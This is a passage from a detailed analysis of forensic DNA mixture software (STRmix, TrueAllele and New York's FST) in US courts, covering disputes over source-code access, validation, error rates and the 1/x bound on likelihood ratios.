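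Accounts conflict about what the programs then reported. Judge Catena's ruling, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016), describes the TrueAllele results as inconclusive and gives no figure for STRmix. Kalafut and colleagues put the STRmix ratio at about 300,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor. They also quote a 2014 email in which Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match and that its totals were mostly negative. Cybergenetics later went further, announcing that TrueAllele had shown Hillary "was not connected to the DNA evidence". A master's thesis, Orozco's *TrueAllele and STRmix* (2023), says that STRmix excluded him. That cannot be right, because it was the prosecution that tried to use the STRmix result.

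The judge did not decide which program was correct. He found STRmix generally accepted under *Frye* but barred its results because the state police laboratory had never validated it on samples processed there. Buckleton, who ran the analysis for the prosecution, had taken some settings from other sources and set the rate of stray alleles to zero. The judge noted that a higher rate would have helped the defendant. In September 2016 he refused to reconsider, and Hillary was acquitted later that month.

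The threshold may have mattered even more here than in California. According to Perlin's slides *Fighting for DNA Justice* (2016), STRmix gave a ratio for the fingernail data of 250 at 60 rfu, 15.5 million at 50 rfu (the threshold Buckleton used) and zero at 40 rfu. Perlin was a competitor helping the defence, and his figures differ from the ratio that Buckleton and his co-authors give. If his figures are roughly right, lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 rfu turned strong evidence against Hillary into an exclusion.

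### Random error and dependence on assumptions

More runs would not have resolved either case. Averaging runs reduces only the random error, so the average approaches the value implied by the data, the model and the settings. If the analyst changes one of those, the average approaches a different value.

If the log₁₀ ratio from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging a hundred runs reduces the random error to about 12% of the ratio. In the California case, assuming three contributors instead of two changed the ratio by a factor of about 6,000. Averaging a hundred runs under each assumption would measure that difference more precisely but would not reduce it.

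An auditor can measure the random error by changing only the seed, then measure the effect of each assumption by changing one at a time, with several runs at each setting. The replies to Thompson give only one STRmix value for each setting, which is enough to attribute most of a 50,000-fold gap to the threshold but not to explain the remaining factor of 13. Kalafut and colleagues note that STRmix is imprecise for ratios below 1, so some of that factor may be random.

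### What a second program can show

Agreement between two programs is evidence about the parts they do differently. Susik's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler uses nearly the same model of DNA peaks as STRmix but explores it differently, so agreement between the two makes a coding mistake or a failure of the random sampling less likely. It is poor evidence that the model is right, because a flaw in the model would affect both programs.

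Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix*, used this sampler to investigate why STRmix disagrees with a third program, EuroForMix. The disagreement is largest for people who did not contribute to the sample. EuroForMix often gives them ratios near 1, while STRmix gives far lower ones. The sampler's results were close to STRmix's, which suggested that EuroForMix's method caused the disagreement. EuroForMix usually chooses the best-fitting values for quantities such as peak-height scatter separately under each hypothesis. If a non-contributor's genotype fits badly, it can use a larger scatter value when calculating the top of the ratio, which makes the poor fit look less improbable. In some comparisons with non-contributors, its scatter parameter was up to 3.34 times larger under the hypothesis that the person had contributed.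 STRmix instead averages over the plausible values. The explanation is plausible and the data support it, although several of the researchers develop STRmix.

One of their examples also shows how agreement between programs can mislead. It involves the invented person from the NIST exercise who got a ratio of about 430 from Susik's sampler when the number of contributors was correctly set to four. With the number set to three, EuroForMix gave this non-contributor a ratio of about 1.5 million, while STRmix and the sampler both gave less than one in a hundred million. Two of the three programs therefore supported exclusion, which was correct, but their agreement depended on the wrong number of contributors, which all three programs had been given.

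Shared data can cause the same problem. Buckleton and colleagues point out that three studies comparing DNA programs used files from which a clean-up tool had removed genuine stutter peaks. Every program in those studies started from the same damaged data. Adding more programs, as in the five-program comparison in *United States v. Anderson*, helps only to the extent that their inputs and assumptions differ.

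How often two programs agree also depends on what counts as agreement. In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), TrueAllele and STRmix gave results in the same category (supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive) in about 91% of comparisons on 48 mock samples. By that measure, the California results could count as agreement. German forensic experts were more cautious after four programs gave ratios up to 10,000-fold apart on the same samples. According to Buckleton and colleagues, the experts advised laboratories to call any ratio below a million inconclusive.

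When two programs disagree, the choice of program matters, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one to trust. Kalafut and colleagues borrow the forensic scientist Charles Berger's analogy that two conflicting weather forecasts are little use until someone checks each forecaster's record. For DNA software, the equivalent check is calibration. A well-calibrated program produces a likelihood ratio of 100 a hundred times as often for contributors as for non-contributors. An auditor can test this even though, as NIST's review also holds, no single true likelihood ratio exists for a sample. The test requires many samples whose contributors are known, and Thompson adds that they should closely resemble the evidence in the case.

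## New York and New Jersey: what source-code review can show

When two DNA programs disagree, their source code (the instructions programmers write for the computer) might show whether one of them departs from its published method. Developers have usually kept this code from defendants. New York City's crime laboratory withheld its code for years, until a federal judge ordered it to let the defence examine it.

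### A hidden rule in New York's software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to analyse mixtures of several people's DNA. According to ProPublica, the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until it phased the program out in 2017, and repeatedly persuaded courts to refuse defence requests for the source code. Judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order the code's disclosure. In July 2016, the ABA Journal reported in *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant at least to a *Daubert* hearing. Caproni also issued a protective order, which limits who may see such material and what they may do with it.

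Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, then carried out what *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* calls the first review of FST's code. He found an undisclosed rule that dropped a locus from the likelihood ratio, without notifying the user, if the allele frequencies there added up to more than 0.97. Neither the publications about FST nor its validation materials indicated that the developers intended this. The fullest court account of the rule is in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court.

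Leaving out a locus can hurt a suspect because some loci count in the suspect's favour. Suppose three loci give likelihood ratios of 8, 5 and 0.05. Together they give a ratio of 2, which is almost no evidence either way. Without the third locus, the ratio is 40.

In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams, measured the effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The rule applied to 104 of the 439 samples (23.7%) and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not there. That percentage may not hold for criminal cases, since casework samples may differ from those in the study.

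The validation study did not expose the rule, even though the rule affected many validation samples. The Appellate Division notes a suggestion that the rule was added to the code after a validation study had finished, which could explain this. If so, the study tested a different program from the one the laboratory went on to use. Rerunning the same samples on the new version would probably have revealed a change, even to someone who never saw the code.

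The ruling does not say whether FST used random sampling, but this fault did not depend on it. A rule based on allele frequencies works the same way on every run, so repeated runs would not have revealed the fault.

Caproni lifted the protective order in 2017 at ProPublica's request. ProPublica published the code along with defence experts' affidavits that the court had previously redacted (ProPublica, *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). The Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, later told the New Jersey court that the bugs were serious enough that the laboratory stopped using FST. The timing fits that account but does not prove it.

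In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse a *Frye* hearing on FST and on low copy number testing, a technique for analysing very small amounts of DNA. As *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) points out, this did not make FST results inadmissible. The ruling did not help Williams, because the court found the other evidence of guilt overwhelming. In the companion case, *People v. Foster-Bey*, the trial judge had deferred completely to another judge, who had accepted FST without a *Frye* hearing. The Court of Appeals held that this was not a sufficient reason to refuse one. The New Jersey Appellate Division went further in *State v. Rochat* (2022), where it agreed with a man convicted of murder that neither FST nor low copy number testing was generally accepted.

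### What Pickett's lawyers asked for

A *Frye* hearing does not automatically give the defence access to the code. Police arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Traditional DNA analysis could not handle the samples from the guns, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. At the *Frye* hearing, Perlin, the program's inventor, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence requested the code for the versions used in the case, including any components written by others, along with design documents, bug reports, records of software updates, and raw records of the validation studies, including false inclusions and crashes.

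Perlin said that the code ran to about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect it under supervision and on video, with only handwritten notes allowed. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty, and the state wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance. Adams, again the defence expert, objected that he could not compile or run the program under these terms.

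The defence proposed its own protective order. The code would stay on a stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics, nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could see it, and anyone who wilfully broke the order would face civil and criminal sanctions. The expert could use software tools and copy relevant passages into a report. The two sides never agreed on terms, and in June 2020 the trial judge refused the defence's request to review the code.

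### The developers' case

Developers argue that people find errors by running a program, and that reading its source code adds little. The way errors were found in STRmix supports this argument. The Appellate Division conceded that testing had first revealed the errors in that program. Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, found three more by using the program's detailed output to redo its calculations in a spreadsheet.

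The guidelines of the SWGDAM working group, which most American DNA laboratories follow, require testing but no code review. In 2016, the DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics advised that examining code is not a useful way to establish facts in court, because rigorous validation should reveal coding errors. But it said developers should provide the code if a court asks for it, with protection for their commercial interests. STRmix's developers take a similar position in *A "Source" of Error*, accepting that it is dangerous to rely on a program whose workings one cannot see, but warning against treating open code as a simple solution.

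Cybergenetics says that it and other groups have done more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele, none of which needed the source code. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the company also lets either side in a case test the program. This is a substantial offer, because a defence expert can run the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known and count its mistakes.

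The code is also a trade secret. TrueAllele's patents do not disclose its code, which Perlin says contains the company's engineering know-how. He counted at least ten other groups with similar software and argued that they could profit from seeing the code. In a California case described in *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018), he refused access even though the defence lawyer had offered to sign a protective order, and the judge did not compel him to provide it.

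Most courts had sided with the developers. By the time of the *Pickett* ruling, eighteen had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code, several after hearing Perlin testify. A year later, in *The People v. John Wakefield*, the New York Court of Appeals upheld a trial judge's decision, made after a *Frye* hearing, to admit TrueAllele evidence. A judge in Washington, D.C., found that defence experts could see STRmix's code but that courts did not need it to judge the program's reliability, according to a STRmix press release, *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (PR Newswire). A federal appeals court also rejected a demand for TrueAllele's code in *United States v. Anderson* (2026).

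### Why the Appellate Division ordered access

In February 2021, the Appellate Division overruled the trial judge. It accepted that TrueAllele's code was a trade secret, but said that trade-secret law protects against competitors and was never meant to hide relevant information from a criminal defendant. A protective order could serve both interests. The court thought the company's terms were unusually harsh. A model order from the federal court in northern California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, contains no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

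The eighteen refusals did not persuade the Appellate Division. The first appeal court to consider the question, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had relied on Perlin's view that validation was enough and on two studies he had co-written. Later courts cited that decision without looking much further, and the Appellate Division called the result a "house of cards". By 2021 there were 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had co-written six of the seven and advised on the other. None had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

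New Jersey's own experience also supported disclosure. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court had made the manufacturer of a breathalyser release its code, and outside reviewers found significant errors. The Appellate Division still required a defendant to show a particular need for the code, which Pickett did. To decide whether there is such a need, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else unusual about the case.

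Parts of the court's reasoning are weaker than the result. The opinion at one point attributes the discovery of STRmix's errors to a court forcing its developers to reveal the code, but later concedes that testing had found them first. It also says that the errors produced false results in sixty cases. When the computer scientist Mats Heimdahl made a similar claim in a later New Jersey case, cross-examination showed that it was inaccurate. FST is therefore the only DNA program in the opinion that clearly shows why reading code matters.

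The court also argued that because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, examining the code is the closest substitute. The court overlooked calibration, which an auditor can check with enough samples of known origin. But a calibration check applies only to the version tested, so the court had good reason to also order disclosure of the software's change records.

### What the experts found in STRmix

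In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), experts were able to read the source code for two versions of STRmix. Prosecutors had charged Caneiro with the 2018 murders of a couple and their two children. Judge Marc Lemieux of the Superior Court heard twelve days of testimony and argument in late 2024, after New Jersey had replaced *Frye* with a standard close to *Daubert*.

Adams had spent three days with the code for version 2.5.11 in November 2022. He could not build a working copy, so he could not run the software or confirm that it matched the version used in the case. Lemieux faulted him for not asking the developers for help, either then or in the eight months before he submitted his report, and gave his opinions minimal weight.

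Paul Martin, a computer scientist, looked at both versions. He studied only some parts in detail, and the defence had not hired him to look for bugs or run the program. He called the code professional and said it met most reasonable engineering standards. But version 2.5.11 lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the memory set aside for them, and he saw no sign that anyone had tested its components separately. Neither expert identified a bug, as the defence admitted.

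The defence argued that this proved little, because three days of reading and a general survey could easily miss an error, and so could tests on samples of known origin. A program may contain instructions that apply only to unusual inputs, so it can handle every test sample correctly and still fail on the next one. The defence said STRmix needed independent verification and validation.

Verification checks that software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Engineers use "validation" more broadly than forensic scientists do, and Adams and Matthews (2021), who were defence experts in another case, stress that these processes are distinct from a crime laboratory's own validation. To make them independent, the developer gives them to people who did not write the program, who answer to different managers, and whose budget the developer does not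 control. IEEE 1012, a standard from a professional body for engineers, sorts systems into four levels by how much harm a failure could do, and calls for more independence as the potential harm increases.

Adams put STRmix at the highest level because a false result could deprive someone of their liberty. Buckleton would put it between levels three and four, and he testified that its testing was already independent in all three respects. He said that separate teams write and test the code, and that the programmers are civil servants on government salaries. Adams gave STRmix the lowest rating for independence because ESR, the institute that tests it, also helps develop it. He still thought it came closer to meeting IEEE 1012 than any other DNA program.

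### Why the judge admitted the evidence

Lemieux ruled for the prosecution on March 6, 2025. IEEE 1012 is voluntary, and no regulator requires DNA software to follow it. STRmix and both laboratories met the standards for laboratory accreditation and for access to the national DNA database, which require testing but don't mention this kind of independence.

He also rejected the comparison with safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls or car brakes, whose failure causes harm before anyone can intervene, because a DNA result reaches a jury only through an expert witness whom the defence can cross-examine. This is true, but cross-examination is a limited safeguard against software errors, because a lawyer has to know about an error to ask about it. FST was in use for about five years before a defence expert could see the rule that removed loci.

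He reasoned that verification mostly shows whether developers followed the right steps in the right order. STRmix's developers had built it gradually, correcting mistakes along the way, and had written the requirements document afterwards. They could not go back and develop it differently, and doing so would not show whether the program works. He treated the experts' code review as a form of peer review, while accepting that passing it "only shows that no affirmative proof of unreliability was found". But he regarded the defence's confidence that undiscovered bugs existed as speculation.

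He gave more weight to test results. One study combined 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, and 89 American laboratory systems had validated STRmix for their own use. In the studies he cited, the program favored including between 0.1% and 1.35% of non-contributors overall and favored excluding between about 2% and 6% of contributors. He did not accept that every such result was an error, since a non-contributor can share many alleles with a mixture by chance. He left it to the jury to decide whether there had been enough testing.

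The defence had also objected that STRmix's published developmental validation dated from 2016 and did not cover the versions in the case. Lemieux agreed about the study but accepted Buckleton's testimony that the developers had tested every version internally. An auditor should give the FST episode more weight here than the court did. An update can change a single result drastically, as the comparison of STRmix versions 2.5 and 2.9 showed, so an auditor who relies on tests of an earlier version needs to know exactly what has changed since.

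The hearing also showed the value of having a working copy of the software. While cross-examining an analyst from Bode, the private laboratory that had tested most of the evidence, a defence lawyer ran STRmix on one of the samples. It gave a likelihood ratio of 9,730 in favour of including a person whom the analyst had excluded by eye. The analyst explained that the laboratory used to allow exclusions at a locus where one allele was only a placeholder, but had since changed its policy. Bode would not have reported a ratio that low, and the judge still found her credible. Reading STRmix's code would not have uncovered the discrepancy, because the rule was in the laboratory's procedures.

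### What reviewers are free to say

Lafon Ellis, like Pickett, obtained an order for TrueAllele's code in February 2021. Cybergenetics had reported a likelihood ratio of 21.4 trillion linking Ellis to DNA on a gun. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania asked whether the company would disclose the code under conditions. The company refused, but proposed terms in case the court ordered disclosure anyway, which it did. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported Pickett's appeal, the court ruled that the company's interest in secrecy could not outweigh the defendant's rights. *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022) describes this as the first federal order to disclose TrueAllele's code, and notes that the protective order covered much more than the code.

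The order gave Ellis's experts access but did not determine whether TrueAllele worked. It also barred them from disclosing what they saw, so the public might never learn of any fault they found. In New York, the public could read the full case against FST only because a judge later lifted the protective order there.

Confidentiality can also weaken an expert's evidence in later cases. In *Caneiro*, Adams suggested that he knew of serious flaws in STRmix from earlier reviews but said that confidentiality terms prevented him from describing them. The judge counted his failure to reproduce them against his credibility. That was fair to the prosecution, which could not answer unstated criticisms, but it means that each new reviewer may have to find the same flaws again. Cybergenetics has since softened its position on access. In a 2025 statement, *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket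 Hat Case*, the company says that it provides confidential access to its code, but confidentiality can still keep reviewers from describing flaws in later cases.

### From a line of code to an error rate

Adams could find FST's rule by reading the code because it was a written instruction that did not match the written description of the method. A reviewer can look for other mismatches, such as a formula that differs from the published one, a setting missing from the manual, or a change made after validation. A reviewer who finds one also knows what to test. Someone who knew about the 0.97 cut-off could compare results for mixtures just above and just below it, which a tester without the code might never think to do.

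But the code did not show how often the rule mattered. Matthews and colleagues had to go back to the laboratory's samples to get the figure of 104 in 439. Even code with no mistakes would not show how often a DNA program supports the wrong person, because that depends on the samples it receives. In a program that uses MCMC, the code shows how the chains move and when they stop, but not whether they will find the right genotype in a particular mixture.

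A review that finds no bugs also does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. The zero-failure bound is calculated from the number of independent trials, and reading 170,000 lines of code without finding an error does not count as 170,000 trials.

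## United States v. Anderson: error rates accepted without source code

In United States v. Anderson, the court accepted an error rate for TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, while refusing the defence access to its source code. Reading a program's code cannot produce an error rate. The case began when Pennsylvania State Police found a gun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID and two loaded magazines. Prosecutors charged Anderson, who was on parole, with unlawful possession. A swab from the gun contained DNA from several people, and the state laboratory could not say whether Anderson was one of them. Cybergenetics ran the laboratory's data through TrueAllele, which gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of Anderson being a contributor.

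In *United States v. Anderson*, Chief Judge Matthew Brann (2023) admitted the result after a two-day *Daubert* hearing. Perlin testified for the government, and Adams and Matthews testified for the defence. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so there was no trial, but he kept the right to appeal. On March 26, 2026, a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Emil Bove (2026) wrote that TrueAllele is "reliable enough" and that the defence should raise any flaws in cross-examination at trial.

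The panel decided only whether Brann had abused his discretion by admitting the 11.5 trillion figure, not whether the figure was right. Bove gave five grounds, which follow the *Daubert* factors: TrueAllele can be tested, its error rates are low, standards govern its use, scientists have peer-reviewed it, and its field generally accepts it.

### What the defence received instead of the code

For the first factor, Bove held it was enough that laboratories could test TrueAllele on mixtures from known people, though he also cited 42 validation studies. The defence had received:

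- the algorithm, meaning the mathematical method that the code carries out;
- use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson;
- about 27,000 other DNA profiles from a university research laboratory;
- records of tests on the server, which separates mixtures, and on the interface, which calculates likelihood ratios;
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes.

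This was substantial access, but the defence ran no tests with it, as Perlin points out in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. Perlin had testified that TrueAllele may take a day to solve one problem, so a single machine would need about 74 years to solve all 27,000. But a few hundred mixtures resembling the one on the gun would have been enough to look for a false-positive rate of around 1%.

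The change log is a weaker substitute for the code, because it lists only the faults the developers noticed. Bove suggested that the defence could have compared the disclosed materials with the public source code of other DNA programs. The comparison would show how others had solved the same problem, but not whether Cybergenetics had made a mistake in its own code.

Stephen McConnell, a lawyer who writes for the *Drug and Device Law* blog, thought the opinion mostly sound but was uneasy about this part. He argued that refusing access to the code leaves the expert's testimony resting on a black box, and that a protective order could have addressed the company's concerns. Bove wrote that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device" and that other rules already require prosecutors to disclose evidence. But the rules he cited mainly cover what the prosecution team possesses, and Cybergenetics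 keeps its code private. The ruling does not decide whether a judge may order access under the discovery rules, as the judge in *Ellis* did.

### Five programs with "similar" results

Cybergenetics also ran five other programs on the gun data. Bove wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin's column gives the actual figures:

| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
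| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

The highest of the six figures is ten billion times the lowest, but all six support the same conclusion. The three lowest come from simpler programs that do not model peak heights, so lower ratios are expected from them. The other two programs do model peak heights, and their figures were within a factor of five of TrueAllele's. A coding mistake in TrueAllele alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the match, though all six programs started from the same data.

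### The Virginia study

Bove's main figure for the error rate was 0.005%, from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, which Perlin wrote with colleagues at Cybergenetics and Virginia's state laboratory. They used 92 pieces of evidence from 72 criminal cases and made 111 comparisons with known people, 101 of which matched. To measure false positives, they compared each of the 101 matching genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from the evidence with 10,000 computer-generated genotypes from each of three populations (Black, Caucasian and Hispanic). That made 3,030,000 comparisons with simulated people, who could not have contributed to the evidence.

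TrueAllele wrongly gave a ratio above 1 in 133 of them, or 0.0044%. Large false ratios were much rarer than small ones:

| Likelihood ratio | False positives at or above it | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10 | 33 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 606,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 3.03 million |
| 10,000 | 0 | none |

The largest false ratio was about 6,000. In court, Perlin said the rate for ratios between 100 and 10,000 was one in a million, which is roughly right. He then gave it as 0.00001%, which is ten times too low.

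These measurements come from a favourable set of samples. The researchers left out the ten comparisons in which TrueAllele had found no match. The remaining 101 had an average ratio of 113 billion, so the program had usually narrowed the contributor's genotype to a few possibilities. Few random people share those genotypes. A poor sample leaves many possibilities open, so more people can get a ratio slightly above 1. Trained staff had also reviewed each analysis and chosen a representative result from runs that agreed. The sample from Anderson's gun was a four-person mixture, but at most eight of the 92 Virginia items had four contributors.

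The random genotypes also included no close relatives of the contributors. The program built them by drawing alleles according to their frequency in the population, but brothers share many more alleles than strangers do. The 3,030,000 comparisons were not independent, because they all came from 101 inferred genotypes.

Brann took his definition of an error rate from *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded a STRmix result. The Sixth Circuit defined the rate as how often the program falsely suggests that a suspect matches. It relied on a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. The 0.9% that STRmix failed to exclude is about 200 times TrueAllele's rate in Virginia, but each court considered the rate before it low enough, and neither said what rate would be too high. The gap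 doesn't show that TrueAllele is the better program, because the two studies used different samples.

### One in 146 trillion

Perlin also gave an error rate specific to Anderson's case. He said that only one person in 146 trillion would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did.

Nobody could have measured this figure. By the zero-failure bound, a tester would need about 438 trillion (3 × 146 trillion) independent comparisons, none with a ratio as high as Anderson's, to support it with 95% confidence. That is about 145 million times as many comparisons as the Virginia study made, and it would take 14 years at a million comparisons per second.

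The figure must therefore come from a model. Perlin testified that TrueAllele had calculated match statistics for "all people on earth and all possible genotypes" and compared them with Anderson's. A program can do this without listing every genotype. It uses the probabilities it has already assigned at each locus to calculate the possible ratios and how common each would be, then combines the loci, assuming they are independent.

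Brann held that one in 146 trillion was not an error rate for the method, because it applied to a single result and came from the program the defence was challenging. He relied on the validation studies instead. Bove praised Brann's analysis but listed the figure among the error rates without mentioning that Brann had rejected it. Bove concluded that the various estimates of the error rate all suggested it was very low. The outcome might well have been the same without that figure, but an appeal court has now treated a modelled number as if it were comparable to a measured one.

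### Why strangers rarely get large ratios

Such small numbers have a sound mathematical basis. If the model is correct, the probability that a non-contributor gets a likelihood ratio of *x* or more is at most 1/*x*.

Let *p*(*g*) be the frequency of genotype *g* in the population, and let *q*(*g*) be the probability that the program gives to *g* as the contributor's genotype after analysing the evidence. TrueAllele's ratio for a person with that genotype is *q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*). The average ratio for people picked at random is

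Σ *p*(*g*) × *q*(*g*)/*p*(*g*) = Σ *q*(*g*) = 1,

because the probabilities of all the possible genotypes add up to 1. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of these people have a ratio of at least *x*. They alone add at least *f* × *x* to the average. No ratio is negative, so nobody else can bring the average back down, and *f* × *x* cannot exceed 1. Therefore

*f* ≤ 1/*x*.

For a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the limit is one person in 11.5 trillion. Perlin's figure is about 13 times smaller, which is consistent with the limit. The true share can be far below the limit. In Virginia, the limit for a ratio of 100 was one comparison in 100, but only one in 606,000 reached that ratio.

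The limit does not show that the program is right, because the derivation never requires *q* to be right. The two-person mixture with alleles 12, 14 and 16 illustrates this. The program gave the second contributor's possible pairs (14,16), (12,16) and (16,16) weights of 70%, 25% and 5%. People with those pairs make up 2%, 2% and 1% of the population, and their ratios are 35.9, 12.8 and 2.6. Everyone else has a ratio of zero, so the average ratio across the population is 0.02 × 35.9 + 0.02 × 12.8 + 0.01 × 2.6 = 1.

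Suppose a coding mistake swaps the first and last weights. The ratios become 3.8, 19.2 and 53.8, and the average is still 1. A suspect with 16,16 now gets a ratio 21 times too high, but the program still satisfies the 1/*x* limit.

Comparison with random genotypes is therefore a poor test of whether a program has inferred the right genotype. A program that ignored the evidence and invented a full genotype for each sample would match almost no random people, so its false-positive rate could be lower than TrueAllele's. But it would not have matched 101 real people, so the Virginia results are good evidence that TrueAllele extracts real information from the samples. They are weaker evidence that it does so correctly each time. The samples came from criminal cases, and the researchers used the low false-positive rate as a reason to assume that the matched people had contributed, an assumption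 that tests on laboratory-made mixtures do not need.

Sampling cannot directly confirm the average of 1 either. The 133 false positives in Virginia contribute less than 0.005 to it, and most of the other ratios were too small to matter. This shortfall doesn't indicate a fault, because most of the average comes from chance matches with enormous ratios, which are too rare to turn up in three million comparisons.

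The limit also covers only coincidental matches among people picked at random, and police do not choose suspects that way. A suspect may be the contributor's brother, or may share many alleles with the true contributors, like the invented person in the NIST exercise. A laboratory may also mix up two samples. The Virginia paper cites an error rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for human review of simple single-person samples, even when two people check each one. If mistakes of any kind falsely implicated one innocent suspect in a million, the one in 146 trillion chance of a coincidental match would make no practical difference to the overall false-positive rate.

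### Operator and coding errors

Anderson's lawyers argued that the error rates left out mistakes by the analysts who run TrueAllele. They choose the number of contributors, set parameters for how far the DNA has degraded, and decide how many times to run the program. Bove replied that the Third Circuit had already accepted fingerprint comparison, which leaves more to the examiner's judgement, and that the defence could have found such mistakes by testing.

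The comparison with fingerprints sets a low standard, but the second reply is persuasive, because anyone with a working copy of the program can change the number of contributors and see how the result changes. Cybergenetics had run the gun data five times and reported consistent results, but these are little evidence about the choice of that number if every run used the same one.

The argument about coding errors is harder to dismiss. A defence expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines. Perlin answered that an error affecting a likelihood ratio was "hypothetically possible" but that extensive testing had not produced one. Bove called the defence's concern speculation because nobody had linked the average to TrueAllele.

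An industry average is weak evidence about one program, and most coding errors would not change a likelihood ratio. But the most direct way to show that the average applies to TrueAllele would be to examine its code, which the court refused to order. Bove partly answered this by noting that one of the defence experts had already seen the code in *Ellis*, named no relevant fault at the hearing, and had not asked to be released from that case's protective order. This counts against the defence in *Anderson*, but it would not apply to a defendant whose experts had never seen the code.

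### Standards, peer review and acceptance

Bove relied on SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines and a 2020 national standard for validating DNA software. The evidence that TrueAllele complied was a summary written by Cybergenetics. The defence disputed parts of the summary, and Bove left those disputes for cross-examination. He decided whether the law required DNA software to meet engineering standards such as IEEE 1012, but took no position on whether it should meet them.

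Anderson also objected that the Pennsylvania laboratory had never validated TrueAllele. Both courts answered that the laboratory had only prepared the DNA data, so Cybergenetics was responsible for validating the software. In the Hillary case, where Buckleton rather than the state laboratory had run STRmix, the court had excluded the result over a similar lack of validation. Perlin testified that STRmix needs settings from earlier laboratory data, while TrueAllele learns them from the evidence. If so, TrueAllele may depend less on tests at the laboratory that supplied the data, but testing it on mixtures prepared there would still be the best way to check.

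Eight of the 42 validation studies were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-written seven of the eight. Bove thought this mattered little because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. The court in *Gissantaner* had also said that peer review does not require independent authors. But reviewers assess a manuscript and do not usually repeat the work. Brann recorded the defence's point that these reviewers had access to neither TrueAllele nor its code. Matthews testified that this was unsurprising, since they were not trying to verify the software. In one study, Cybergenetics and a crime laboratory in Cleveland each analysed the same data on their own computers and got the same match statistics. This is a more direct check than peer review, but it supports only the claim that results can be repeated across sites, not that they are correct.

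As evidence of general acceptance, Perlin testified that about 400 organisations and more than 250 criminal defence teams had used TrueAllele, and that American courts had admitted it in 37 cases. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) now counts more than fifty admissions and nine appeal rulings, all in the program's favour. The count covers only rulings on admissibility, so it leaves out *Pickett*. Perlin's column lists courts in Hawaii, New York and Louisiana that relied on Brann's opinion, so the admissions do not represent fifty separate scientific assessments.

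The defence argued that computer scientists and software engineers do not accept TrueAllele as reliable. Bove held that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification. He saw no obvious limit to a rule that every science using software must also satisfy software engineers. That worry is reasonable, but the dispute was partly about whether the code carries out the method correctly, and forensic geneticists have no special expertise in that. Bove also set aside a Ninth Circuit ruling on STRmix that had relied on a draft of NIST's review.

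### Proposed Rule 707

Courts could apply *Daubert* in *Anderson* because Perlin testified as an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, does not clearly cover a program's output when no expert presents it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) gives the example of a witness who runs a facial-recognition system without knowing how it works. To fill this gap, the federal courts' advisory committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

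According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman reports that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. They disagreed about whether such evidence should always require an expert, since unbiased validation tests might also show that a system is reliable.

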